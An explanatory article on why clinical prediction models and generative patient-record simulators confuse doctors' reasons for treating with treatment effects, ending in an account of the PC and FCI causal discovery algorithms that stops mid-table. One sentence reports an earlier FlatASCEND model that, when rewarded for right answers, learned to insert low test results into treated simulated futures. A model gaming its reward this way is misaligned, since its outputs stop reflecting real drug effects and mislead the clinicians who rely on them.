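In the mid-1990s, a large multi-institution project tested whether machine learning could identify which pneumonia patients needed hospital care and which could safely stay at home. One of its programs produced human-readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A system that used the predictions to keep low-risk patients at home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that lowered their risk.

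The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset versus 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The team still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They reasoned that if the rule-based program had learned the asthma pattern, the networks must have too, perhaps along with other dangerous patterns that nobody could see.

Caruana and colleagues revisited the problem using data on 14,199 of these patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died. Their model adds up a separate curve for each input and for a few pairs of inputs, so an expert can inspect, delete or redraw each one. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843). It again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original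 project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

The asthma curve showed exactly how the model used the asthma entry, so it was a model-faithful explanation. Doctors needed medical knowledge to see that acting on it would be dangerous. The curve may even have reflected a kind of causal effect, because asthma led to intensive care, which saved lives. But it couldn't show the risk for an asthmatic patient whom doctors sent home. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana said that the same pneumonia model is right for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

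Van Geloven and colleagues describe such predictions as risks "under current care". They find the same problem in QRISK3, which UK doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Its developers ignored statins that people started during follow-up. A person may therefore appear low-risk because similar people soon began treatment.

Restricting the data to patients who had the same treatment doesn't solve this either. A review of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs, found 58 studies. All used data only from patients who had received ECMO, yet the main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Those studies had no data on how similar patients fared without the machine.

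### When the model's contrast is a causal effect

Someone can compute a model's contrast for a treatment by entering "yes" and then "no", with all other inputs $x$ unchanged, and subtracting one prediction from the other. If the model has learned the right probabilities, this equals the average causal effect among patients with inputs $x$ when

$$P(Y\mid T=t,X=x)=P(Y\mid do(T=t),X=x)$$

for both values of $t$. The way patients entered the dataset must not have created an association of its own, and four further conditions must hold:

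1. The other inputs account for everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome. Feng and colleagues note that this fails when doctors act on information they don't record, such as an impression of frailty or the family's wishes.
2. Both options were possible for every kind of patient. If a hospital always starts dialysis once creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) passes 3.0, it has no untreated patients above that level. A prediction for them without dialysis is then a guess based on healthier people.
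3. None of the other inputs is a consequence of the treatment.
4. The entry corresponds to a definite intervention. "Not taking blood pressure medication" may cover people who never needed it as well as people who have just stopped. An entry such as haemoglobin is vaguer still, because a transfusion and iron tablets can both raise it and may affect survival differently.

Randomisation meets the first two conditions by design. Van Geloven and colleagues consider randomised trials the only data from which purely predictive methods can learn treatment effects, although trials are often small and exclude many patients. Developers working with ordinary records typically choose inputs that improve accuracy, and there is little reason to expect those inputs to meet the conditions by chance. Sanchez and colleagues point out that observational data alone cannot establish that the inputs meet all the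 conditions.

A network with thousands of inputs probably reduces confounding, because it can pick up unrecorded severity indirectly from the pattern of tests, drugs and earlier admissions. But a longer list of inputs is also more likely to include consequences of the treatment, and a more detailed history makes it harder to find patients who share it and had the other treatment. The same conditions apply when a generative model simulates a patient's future after someone adds a treatment to the record.

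High accuracy is weak evidence that a model has learned the contrast correctly. In the invented hospital, a model that used severity and ignored the drug would have an AUROC of 0.68. Adding the drug's exact effect would raise the AUROC to only 0.69, even though giving the drug to everyone instead of no one would prevent nearly a third of deaths. A developer who selected models by AUROC would have little reason to prefer the model that included the drug.

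### Predictions that make themselves true

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, the model changes what happens to patients, and a harmful model can then score well on the usual checks of accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical centre that wants to reduce overtreatment with radiotherapy in end-stage cancer. The centre has been treating everyone and decides to treat only those likely to live longest. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so doctors stop treating them. But these were the patients who benefited from radiotherapy, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

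Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two types of tumour are equally common. Six-month survival is 70% for slow-growing tumours, with or without radiotherapy. For fast-growing tumours it is 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without. When the centre adopts the model, 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months. This widens the survival gap between the two groups, so the model's AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75.

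Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result for settings where the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the new policy depends on one yes-or-no feature. If the treatment harms nobody and doctors give it only to patients with a good prognosis, the AUROC can never fall after the model comes into use, however accurate the model was on past data. Whether patients gain or lose depends on the old policy. If the hospital used to treat everyone, a rise in AUROC means that the group losing treatment is doing worse. If it used to treat no one, a rise means that the group gaining treatment is doing better. In simulations, some policies harmed patients while the AUROC stayed stable or rose, even when treatment effects were not extreme.

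A model that helps patients can also look inaccurate, as Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. Suppose a model warns that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours, and doctors prevent it with fluids and hydrocortisone. The more often they succeed, the more the model seems to overestimate the risk. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

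Calibration, the other common check, doesn't solve the problem. If a model is calibrated, then 30% of the patients given a 30% risk, for example, go on to have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past data will stay calibrated after deployment only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where the treatment makes no difference. A model that stays perfectly calibrated has therefore been useless for deciding on treatment. If a model leads doctors to change an effective treatment for some group, that group's outcomes change and the old prediction no longer fits.

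Retraining can make the problem worse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that refuses ECMO to anyone with a predicted survival chance below 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Such patients then die without ECMO, so the next version of the model, trained on their deaths, predicts 0%.

These proofs, simulations and hypothetical cases establish that the harm is possible and that common checks can miss it, but not how often it has happened in real hospitals. There is better evidence that treatment decisions can leave a model without the outcomes it needs to learn from. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,497 patients treated after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them (57%), nobody could know whether they would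 have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors had withdrawn life support or another crisis, such as organ failure, had intervened. Developers have often counted such patients as not having recovered. Shen and colleagues warn that a model trained this way largely learns when doctors limited treatment in the past.

They instead asked three to five experts to estimate each of these patients' chances had treatment continued. Models with a similar AUROC on the patients with known outcomes could give quite different probabilities for the others. The experts' estimates are informed guesses, so they can't show which model was right. But because the models disagreed, a good score on patients with known outcomes is weak evidence that a model is accurate for patients whose doctors are considering withdrawing treatment.

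Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which randomly chosen groups of caregivers have access to the model and others don't. Such trials directly test whether patients do better with the model, but Balcarcel and colleagues warn that they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Researchers who instead use existing records to evaluate a model have to specify what using it involves. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) distinguishes care without the model from four ways of using it. Doctors may follow its recommendations strictly or modify them, and the hospital may carry out all the treatments they intend or only some. A study that recorded only whether a hospital had the model would combine these different uses, and its result might not apply to another hospital that installed the model.

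## What happens when a treatment is written into a simulated patient record?

A model trained to continue health records can also continue an edited one. Researchers can take a real patient's record up to a certain hour, add a drug order that no doctor gave, and let the model generate the following days. Comparing the results with simulations that lack the order seems to show what the drug would do. Some developers want to choose treatments this way. *EHR-MPC* (2026) describes a system for sepsis that learns how patients' records unfold and then plans treatment by searching its simulations, so an error in a simulated drug effect could lead to a harmful recommendation. In a recent test on intensive-care records, such simulations reproduced the side effects of drugs but often failed to reproduce a drug's effect on the problem it is supposed to treat.

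### How the comparison works

That test comes from Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, which is also the name of their model. Suppose a blood test shows that a patient's potassium is too high. Their procedure then has five steps:

1. They cut the record at the high reading and give the model the history up to that point.
2. In the treatment arm, they insert an order for a drug such as insulin, which moves potassium from the blood into the cells. They place it after the delay that is typical in real records.
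3. In the control arm, they insert nothing and forbid all the drugs under comparison. Whenever the model generates an order for one of them, the program discards it and draws a different event.
4. The model generates 50 futures for each arm, one event at a time, drawing each event from its predicted probabilities. After the inserted order, care continues as the model predicts.
5. They subtract the share of control futures in which an outcome occurs from the share of treated futures in which it occurs, and average the difference over many patients.

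Statisticians call this Monte Carlo g-computation. It extends the adjustment formula to a whole sequence of events. For a history $h$, an inserted order $a$ and later events $e_1,\dots,e_n$:

$$P(Y\mid do(a),h)=\sum_{\text{futures with }Y}\;\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(e_k\mid h,a,e_1,\dots,e_{k-1})$$

There are too many possible futures to sum over, so the program samples some and counts. The right side contains only ordinary conditional probabilities, which the model learned from past patients. It therefore equals the left side only under the same conditions as a single yes-or-no contrast, chiefly that nothing unrecorded influenced both the treatment order and the outcome, and that similar patients were treated both ways. Sampling more futures reduces random error but does not make these conditions true. Because the control arm withholds the drugs throughout the simulation, the conditions must also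 hold for every later decision about the drugs.

### TWICE as a forecaster

Lyu and colleagues trained TWICE, a transformer with 79 million weights, on the intensive-care records of 127,332 patients at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. They used 50 simulated futures per patient to predict 19 outcomes, most of them within the next day. TWICE had a mean AUROC of 0.836 without being trained on any of these tasks, compared with 0.834 for the best of 144 supervised set-ups trained on each task. It was better at predicting the start of ventilation and falls in blood pressure, and worse at predicting death. Its simulations were also realistic, in that a patient's real next day overlapped with a simulated one about as much as two of that patient's simulated days overlapped with each other.

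A model that forecasts a patient's course well may still be wrong about the effects of treatment. *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (Xu, Konz and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of 81 transformer models of sepsis. Replacing the recorded drug doses with zeros, or shuffling them at random, left the prediction error essentially unchanged, so a model can forecast well while making almost no use of the doses.

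### Side effects, an inert drug and opposite treatments

Lyu and colleagues therefore tested the simulated drug effects against controls, meaning comparisons with a known answer. They fixed the outcomes and the expected directions in advance. Some of the results were:

| Situation | Inserted order | Outcome | Change in its probability | Expected direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High potassium | Insulin | Glucose below 70 mg/dL within 6 hours | +0.031 | Yes |
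| Start of ventilation | Dexmedetomidine | Heart rate below 50 within 6 hours | +0.033 | Yes |
| Start of ventilation | Propofol | Mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg within 2 hours | +0.022 | Yes |
| COVID-19, on a ventilator | Dexamethasone | Glucose above 180 mg/dL within 24 hours | +0.109 | Yes |
| High potassium | Insulin | Next potassium (within 4 hours) below 5.5 mmol/L | +0.018 | Yes |
| High potassium | Potassium chloride | Next potassium (within 4 hours) below 5.5 mmol/L | +0.013 | No |
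| Low blood pressure | Norepinephrine | Next mean arterial pressure (within 1 hour) at least 65 mmHg | −0.014 | No |

The top four rows show side effects. Doctors rarely order a drug for its side effects, so these results are less likely to reflect the reason for the order. TWICE got all four directions right, and two of the effects were specific to the drug. The other drugs tested at high potassium raised the chance of low glucose by at most 0.006, and dexmedetomidine raised the chance of a slow heart rate about twice as much as the other two sedatives did. The propofol result is less impressive because the other sedatives raised the chance of low blood pressure just as much.

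Lyu and colleagues inserted an inert drug, pantoprazole, in every scenario. It reduces stomach acid and shouldn't change potassium, glucose, blood pressure, oxygen or heart rate within hours. Only three of its effects were distinguishable from zero, and none of those exceeded 0.006. This is good evidence that TWICE doesn't treat every order as a sign of severe illness. However, doctors order pantoprazole to prevent stress ulcers, so the test can't show whether TWICE treats an order for a particular problem as a sign of that problem.

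Opposite treatments test this. Potassium chloride adds potassium to the blood, so when potassium is high, it should make a lower reading less likely. In TWICE, adding it to the record made a lower reading more likely, by nearly as much as insulin did. Without this comparison, the insulin result would have looked like a success. For low glucose, and for low oxygen on the ventilator, the opposite treatment also improved the forecast about as much as the right one. Norepinephrine, a vasopressor, is given to raise blood pressure, but it made recovery from low blood pressure less likely. The opposite treatment did not worsen the forecast in any of the four scenarios that compared it with the right one.

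These errors make sense as confounding by indication if an order carries information about the patient that is otherwise missing from the record. Red blood cells sometimes burst in a blood sample and leak potassium, which produces a falsely high reading. A doctor who suspects this may still give potassium chloride, and the next reading will probably be lower. The model could learn that pattern without learning anything false about past patients. Similarly, doctors start norepinephrine when a patient's blood pressure is low and not recovering, so the order is a sign that the next reading will be low too.

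Another possible explanation is that an order changes which simulated futures are counted in the outcome. An outcome such as "next glucose above a threshold" can use only futures that include a glucose measurement. Glucose was measured within the hour in 48% of futures after an inserted dextrose (sugar) order and 41% after an inserted insulin order, compared with 35% in the control arm. This may explain part of the glucose result, but it can't explain the oxygen result, because nearly every simulated patient had an oxygen reading in every arm.

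Lyu and colleagues also checked patients who had received one of the treatments. If TWICE had learned the effects correctly, inserting the real treatment should have improved its forecasts. Inserting it did not clearly improve the forecast for any of the 26 pairs of treatment and outcome, and for one pair the forecast was clearly better without it. This is a weak test, though, because most inserted orders changed the probabilities by only a few hundredths.

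### Older methods and two trials

Lyu and colleagues tested whether other kinds of model would avoid the errors by applying two standard methods to the same scenarios. The first, an S-learner, predicts the outcome from the history and the treatment, with the treatment entry switched on and then off. It did worse than TWICE, predicting that norepinephrine would lower the chance of an adequate blood pressure by 0.147, about ten times as much as in TWICE, and that insulin would lower the chance of a potassium below 5.5 by 0.110. The second, inverse-probability weighting, gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them. Its estimate was in the same direction, but both choices were plausible in only 113 stays, and the confidence interval included zero. Since different methods made similar errors with the same records, the missing information is a more likely cause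 than the transformer design.

Lyu and colleagues also imitated two randomised trials by simulating patients who met their entry criteria. The ROSE trial had found that early use of a muscle-paralysing drug made no difference to deaths from severe lung failure. In the simulation, the drug raised the probability of death in hospital by 0.013, well within the trial's confidence interval. But no inserted order in either imitation, including pantoprazole, changed the probability of death by more than 0.025, and a model whose predictions barely change with any drug will match every trial that found no effect.

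The RECOVERY trial had found that dexamethasone cut the rate of death by about a third among COVID-19 patients on ventilators (rate ratio 0.64, 95% interval 0.51 to 0.81). TWICE produced a risk ratio of 0.95, with an interval of 0.88 to 1.04 that doesn't overlap the trial's. The comparison is imperfect because TWICE had no access to coronavirus test results, and the simulation and the trial measured death over different periods. Still, a doctor who relied on the simulation would have seen little reason to give dexamethasone, even though it reduces deaths in these patients.

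### Ten drug comparisons in FlatASCEND

A smaller model produced similarly mixed results. In *FlatASCEND*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) trained a transformer with 14.5 million weights on MIMIC-IV. For each of ten comparisons, they took about 500 patients who had received a drug, cut each record just before the first dose, and generated 200 futures in a treatment arm and 200 in a comparison arm. They measured effects on laboratory values in quintiles, five bands that each hold a fifth of the readings, so an effect of +0.1 is a tenth of a band.

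| Comparison | Simulated effect | How the study scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin on INR (clotting time) | +0.052 | Right, mechanism |
| Steroid on glucose | +0.119 | Right, mechanism |
| Furosemide versus spironolactone on potassium | −0.061 | Right, mechanism |
| Diuretic on potassium | −0.040 | Right, mechanism |
| Vasopressor on death | +6.9 percentage points | Right, prescribing pattern |
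| Statin on death in sepsis | −0.4 percentage points | Right, prescribing pattern |
| Insulin on glucose | +0.104 | Wrong |
| Anticoagulants as a class on INR | −0.011 | Wrong |
| Steroid on death in sepsis | +1.4 percentage points | Wrong |
| Statin on glucose (no effect expected) | +0.012 | Wrong |

Nine of the ten effects were statistically significant; the exception was the effect for anticoagulants as a class. Significance here means only that the simulated futures differed consistently between the arms, not that the effect was real. Insulin, which lowers glucose, appeared to raise it by twice as much as warfarin raised clotting time.

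Sainsbury and colleagues count "vasopressors raise mortality" as correct, although they explain that it reflects confounding by indication and not an effect of the drug. The model made the same kind of error with insulin, which doctors give to patients with high glucose, but the study counts that result as wrong. Both answers are right if the model is judged on whether it matches the records, and wrong if it is judged on what the drugs do.

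The two statin results raise a similar problem. Both effects were tiny but statistically significant, where trials or pharmacology suggest roughly no effect. The study scores one as right and the other as wrong. FlatASCEND therefore has four clear successes out of ten, and possibly one more, when judged by what the drugs actually do.

To test whether the model was using each patient's history, Sainsbury and colleagues repeated three comparisons with 200 patients after shuffling the order of events in the record. The steroid effect on glucose shrank by half, from +0.155 to +0.077, and the diuretic effect on potassium shrank from −0.048 to −0.022. The false insulin effect hardly changed (+0.047 in order, +0.054 shuffled). They conclude that the model draws on the patient's situation for real drug effects but not for confounded ones. With only three comparisons, this is suggestive at best. The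 insulin result is also discouraging, because an intact history should have helped the model account for why the doctor ordered insulin, and so made the false effect considerably smaller.

### One drug ordered for different reasons

TWICE reports conflicting results for insulin and blood sugar. After a high potassium reading, an insulin order made dangerously low glucose more likely, which is correct. After a low glucose reading, the order made recovery more likely, which is the reverse of what insulin does. In FlatASCEND, whose patients mostly received insulin for high glucose, insulin appeared to raise glucose. Insulin lowers blood sugar in all three situations, but the results differ because the order indicates something different about the patient in each.

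Inserting a drug order changes the forecast to reflect both what the drug usually does and what is usually true of patients whose doctors order it. The doctor's reason for ordering a drug usually has little to do with its side effects, so a forecast of a side effect can show the drug's own effect. But if the forecast is of the value that prompted the order, the doctor's reason can hide or reverse the drug's apparent effect.

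FlatASCEND's four clear successes fit this explanation. Doctors don't usually prescribe steroids because of a patient's glucose or diuretics because of their potassium, and they start warfarin more because of clots, or the risk of them, than because of an abnormal clotting time. This interpretation was made after the fact, but together with TWICE's planned controls it makes a fairly strong case that these models have learned some real pharmacology but have not separated it from doctors' reasons for prescribing. Correctly predicting a drug's side effect is therefore poor evidence that a model is right about the drug's intended effect, which is usually what a doctor needs to know. Predictions of side effects can also be biased. For example, if doctors avoid a sedative in patients whose blood pressure is already low, the records will make the sedative appear to lower blood pressure less than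 it does.

### Stronger claims for simulated patients

Other projects report more encouraging results, though often for a different ability. In their review, *Medical world models in healthcare*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) found 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model, a model that learns how a patient's state changes over time. They argue that forecasting, simulating a treatment and comparing treatments are separate abilities that require different evidence.

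Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026) report the most impressive comparison with trials in *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology*. Their model, HealthFormer, was trained on data from a research cohort of about 15,000 people. For each of 41 effects from published trials, the researchers created artificial patients who matched the trial's participants, inserted the treatment and compared the predicted change with the trial's result. The predicted change was in the same direction as the trial's in all 41 cases and fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval in 30.

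The 41 matching directions are weaker evidence than they appear. In the comparisons that Lutsker and colleagues describe, the treatment improved the measured value, for example by lowering cholesterol or blood pressure. A model that predicted improvement after any treatment would also have got every direction right. Testing an inert drug or a treatment with the opposite effect would have identified such a model.

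The sizes of the effects are more informative, and many were close to published estimates. HealthFormer predicted that ezetimibe would lower LDL cholesterol by 18.1%, compared with a published 18.6%. But it predicted reductions of about 25% for both rosuvastatin and atorvastatin at high potency, while a trial had found 46% and 37%, respectively. It also predicted that ramipril would lower blood pressure by 10.1%, compared with 2.4% in the trial. Lutsker and colleagues suggest that large changes were rare in their cohort and that their data don't distinguish strong statin doses from moderate ones.

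HealthFormer might really do better than an intensive-care model, for two reasons. Its cohort was measured at planned visits, so a measurement was less often a sign that somebody was worried. Doctors also prescribe statins and blood pressure drugs largely because of values that are in the cohort's records, whereas intensive-care doctors react to much that nobody writes down. Lutsker and colleagues still decline to call the model "a counterfactual or causal engine", because it learned associations.

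In *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data*, Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on more than 200 million ordinary health records from one institution, the University of Tokyo Hospital. They then generated 256 seven-day futures for each of 103,579 starting points. The simulated frequencies of diagnoses, drug orders and tests closely matched the real ones (correlations above 0.98), and the predicted probabilities of events such as death and transfusion were well calibrated. These results concern what happens under the hospital's usual care. Akagi and colleagues say that using the simulator for virtual drug trials may also require rigorous causal inference.

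The same group did edit patients' records in *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026). Among people in hospital with COVID-19, raising the recorded level of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, increased simulated deaths. Raising recorded creatinine also increased simulated deaths and reduced simulated prescriptions of remdesivir, which guidelines advised using cautiously in patients with poor kidney function. These associations are sensible, and the remdesivir result is an example of a model learning how doctors behave. But changing a number in a record doesn't correspond to any particular intervention on the patient. The study did not simulate alternative treatments because that would require robust causal modelling.

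*EHRWorld* (Mu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses causal language much more freely. It describes a family of language models trained "under a causal sequential paradigm" on 110,513 hospital stays. The training arranges events in time order and applies a causal mask, which only prevents later entries from influencing earlier ones. When the input includes a drug or a procedure, the model gives it an empty outcome and adds it to the history. The training then rewards correct predictions of later test results, as in any forecasting model. The patient description supplied from the start also includes diagnoses from the discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of a stay.

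EHRWorld predicted recorded values better than much larger general-purpose language models. Its largest version scored 0.765 on average, compared with 0.618 for GPT-5.2. The score measures agreement with what happened under the treatments patients received, so it is not evidence that the model would correctly predict what would happen under a different treatment.

### Fixing the direction in advance

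One possible repair is to tell the model which way each drug works. Xu and colleagues built a model called PhysioWorld around 70 rules from pharmacology, covering 28 drugs. Each rule gives only a direction, such as that a vasopressor raises blood pressure. At every step, the model makes one prediction with the recorded doses and another with the doses set to zero. The difference $y_c$ is its estimate of what the drugs do to vital sign $c$. If the rules give a direction $\sigma_c$ (+1 for up, −1 for down), the model replaces the estimate with

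$$\Pi(y)_c=\sigma_c\max(\sigma_c y_c,\,0)$$

The correction sets an estimate to zero if it has the wrong sign and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For example, if the model estimated that norepinephrine lowered blood pressure by 4 mmHg, the correction would set that effect to zero, and the corrected state would feed into the next step. When active drugs push in opposite directions, the rules impose no constraint.

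Xu and colleagues then set the doses to zero in test records from MIMIC-IV. PhysioWorld's predictions moved in the direction pharmacology implies in 86% of eligible cases, compared with 36% to 41% for three ordinary sequence forecasters. Since the test uses the same rules as the model, this mainly shows that the constraint carries through to the final predictions. PhysioWorld also made smaller errors than competing models on patients whose doctors used much more or much less of a drug than in the training data, which is more independent evidence. Reversing all the rules made it less accurate than having no rules, so the improvement depended on the pharmacology being right.

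Rewarding a model for right answers can fail badly. Sainsbury and colleagues tried this with an earlier version of FlatASCEND, trained on diabetes records. After the extra training, the model got none of three drug comparisons right, down from all three, because it had learned to insert low test results directly into the simulated futures that included treatment.

PhysioWorld's rules specify only the direction of each effect. The size is estimated from the data, so confounding can still distort it. Doctors already know that norepinephrine raises blood pressure. They are more likely to need to know by how much, or whether the patient will survive, and the rules determine neither. The rules could not have been derived from the records either. When Xu and colleagues estimated the 70 directions from the training data instead, 48% agreed with pharmacology, about what random guessing would achieve.

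## How do constraint-based methods infer causes from observational data?

Records of one drug and one outcome usually aren't enough to separate the drug's effect from the doctor's reason for ordering it. Causal discovery methods therefore analyze many variables together. Different causal graphs imply different independences between variables, so a program can test which independences hold in the data and discard the graphs that don't fit. Researchers call this approach constraint-based because each test result constrains the graph. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines described its two best-known algorithms, PC and FCI, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (first edition 1993). These algorithms can sometimes determine the direction of causation without an experiment, but they often leave several graphs that fit the data equally well.

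### Chains, forks and colliders

Suppose three variables form a row and the outer two have no direct link. The arrows between them can form a chain (through a mediator), a fork (from a confounder) or a collider:

| Structure | Example | Outer variables overall | Outer variables given the middle one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Diabetes → kidney disease → anaemia | Dependent | Independent |
| Fork | Yellow fingertips ← smoking → gum disease | Dependent | Independent |
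| Collider | Diabetes → kidney disease ← hypertension | Independent | Dependent |

The chain and the fork produce the same pattern of independence because conditioning on the middle variable blocks the path in both. Reversing both arrows in the chain also leaves this pattern unchanged, so independence tests can't distinguish these three structures, no matter how many patients are in the data.

A collider produces the opposite pattern, which identifies it and gives the direction of both its arrows. Unless the researcher supplies some directions beforehand, PC must find at least one collider before it can direct any arrows.

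### What the assumptions allow

Independences are facts about data, and three assumptions connect them to causes.

Under the **causal Markov condition**, once we know a variable's direct causes, it is independent of everything except its effects. In the chain above, anaemia is independent of diabetes given kidney disease. The condition implies that variables with no open path between them are independent, so a researcher who finds a dependence can infer a causal connection of some kind. Spirtes and colleagues defend the condition by pointing out that experiments rely on it too. Without it, a difference in outcome between the treated and untreated groups of a trial would not need a causal explanation.

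**Causal faithfulness** is the converse assumption, that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and none from effects that cancel. It allows a researcher who finds two variables independent to infer that neither directly affects the other. Spirtes and colleagues discuss an example by the statistician M. G. Kendall in which this inference would be wrong. Among 450 imaginary patients, the recovery rate was two-thirds both with treatment (100 of 150) and without it (200 of 300). But treatment was associated with a higher recovery rate among men (67% against 56% without it) and a lower one among women (67% against 83%). The two associations cancel exactly, so a researcher who assumed faithfulness would conclude that treatment has no effect on recovery.

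Spirtes and colleagues prove that in linear models, where each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, exact cancellation has probability zero if the weights come from any continuous distribution. But in a limited sample, a near-cancellation looks the same as an exact one.

**Causal sufficiency** means that the data include every common cause of two or more of the measured variables, apart from any that are the same for everyone. It lets a researcher read a remaining link as a direct effect of one variable on the other, because no hidden common cause could have produced it. PC requires all three assumptions, but FCI does not require causal sufficiency. Both also require that the causal graph has no cycles and is the same for every patient, and that the test results are correct. Health records can violate any of these conditions.

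### PC on four variables

Spirtes and Glymour named PC after their first names, Peter and Clark. They published it in 1991, according to the *PC* chapter of the manual for Tetrad, the software that grew out of this work. The following example has four yes-or-no variables: diabetes (D), hypertension (H), kidney disease (K) and anaemia (A). In the true graph, D and H both cause K, and K causes A.

In an invented population of 10,000 people, 20% have diabetes and 40% have hypertension, and the two conditions are independent. Kidney disease affects 5% of people with neither condition, 15% of those with only hypertension, 20% of those with only diabetes and 40% of those with both. Anaemia affects 40% of people with kidney disease and 10% of the rest. The PC algorithm receives the records but not the causal graph.

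PC begins by linking every pair of variables, which gives six edges without arrows for four variables. It then tests each pair for independence, first without conditioning on anything, then conditioning on one other variable, then on two. Whenever a test finds independence, PC deletes the edge and stores the variables it conditioned on, called the separating set.

| Conditioning on | Result | Edge removed | Separating set |
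|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | D and H independent; the other five pairs dependent | D–H | Empty |
| One variable | D and A independent given K | D–A | {K} |
| One variable | H and A independent given K | H–A | {K} |
| Two variables | D–K, H–K and K–A all still dependent | None | – |

In the population, hypertension affects 40% of people with diabetes and 40% of people without it, so the method removes the D–H edge. Anaemia affects 18.4% of people with diabetes and 12.7% of those without it, so D and A are dependent overall. But anaemia affects 40% of people with kidney disease and 10% of people without kidney disease, whether or not they have diabetes, so the method also removes the D–A edge. The three remaining edges, D–K, H–K and K–A, form what researchers call the skeleton of the graph.

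PC now looks for colliders by checking every path of three variables whose ends have no edge between them. It makes the middle variable a collider if that variable is not in the separating set of the two ends. D and H were independent without conditioning on K, which would be impossible in a chain or a fork, so PC draws D → K ← H. For D–K–A and H–K–A, the separating sets contain K, so K isn't a collider on those paths.

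The edge between K and A still lacks a direction. Because D → K, an arrow from A to K would make K a collider between D and A, which the tests have ruled out, so PC draws K → A. In general, if X → Y, Y and Z share an undirected edge, and X and Z share no edge, then the undirected edge must be directed Y → Z. Two other common rules similarly rule out directions that would create a cycle or a new collider.

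PC outputs the true graph without using any dates or medical knowledge. Four variables allow 543 directed acyclic graphs (Kitson, Constantinou and colleagues, 2021, *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning*), so the tests have excluded 542 of them.

### The same data without hypertension

Suppose the records didn't include hypertension. PC would find that D and A are independent given K and that the other pairs are always dependent, which leaves D–K–A. K is in the separating set, so there is no collider and no arrow to build on. Three graphs fit:

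- D → K → A: diabetes causes kidney disease, which causes anaemia.
- D ← K ← A: anaemia causes kidney disease, which causes diabetes.
- D ← K → A: kidney disease causes both.

These graphs form a Markov equivalence class, the set of causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences. Two graphs belong to the same class exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same set of colliders whose outer variables have no edge between them. PC represents the whole class with a completed partially directed acyclic graph, or CPDAG. An edge is drawn as an arrow if it has the same direction in every graph in the class, and as a plain line if its direction varies. Here the CPDAG is D–K–A with no arrows.

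The three graphs have different clinical implications. Preventing diabetes would reduce anaemia only in the first graph, while treating kidney disease would reduce it only in the first and third. A researcher can choose between the graphs by giving the algorithm background knowledge as constraints beforehand. For example, if diabetes is known to come before kidney disease, only the first graph remains.

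Even with hypertension in the data, PC finds the directions in the invented population only because hypertension, which has no direct link to anaemia, is not associated with diabetes. In real patients, diabetes and hypertension often occur together, so PC would keep the edge between them. K would no longer count as a collider, because D and H would be dependent whatever PC conditioned on. The resulting CPDAG would have four edges and no arrows. Eight graphs would fit it, and in two of them anaemia causes kidney disease.

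### What FCI changes

A hidden common cause can make PC draw an arrow that doesn't exist. Suppose that chronic inflammation contributes to both kidney disease and anaemia, but nobody recorded it. Kidney disease is then a collider between diabetes and inflammation, so conditioning on it creates an association between the two. Because inflammation also affects anaemia, diabetes and anaemia remain dependent when PC conditions on kidney disease. PC therefore keeps the edge between them and shows a direct effect of diabetes on anaemia, although the whole effect goes through kidney disease. Spirtes and colleagues describe an imaginary chemist who makes the same mistake. The chemist holds an intermediate compound statistically constant and announces a second reaction pathway, but the result is actually due to an impurity that affects both the intermediate and the product.

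The Fast Causal Inference algorithm (FCI) allows for hidden common causes. It starts by removing edges and marking colliders much as PC does. But when there are hidden common causes, the variables needed to separate a pair may not be neighbours of either one, so PC's search can miss them. FCI uses its provisional colliders to list more variables that might separate each remaining pair, and tests again. It then erases all the marks and works out the directions again with a longer set of rules.

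The result is a partial ancestral graph, or PAG. Each end of an edge carries one of three marks. Provided that the way patients entered the dataset didn't itself create associations, the marks have these meanings:

- An **arrowhead** at a variable means that it does not cause the variable at the other end.
- A **tail** (a plain end) at a variable means that it does cause the variable at the other end, directly or through others.
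- A **circle** means that the independences don't settle the matter. Some graphs that fit the data have an arrowhead there and others have a tail.

| Edge | What it means |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X causes Y, perhaps through other variables |
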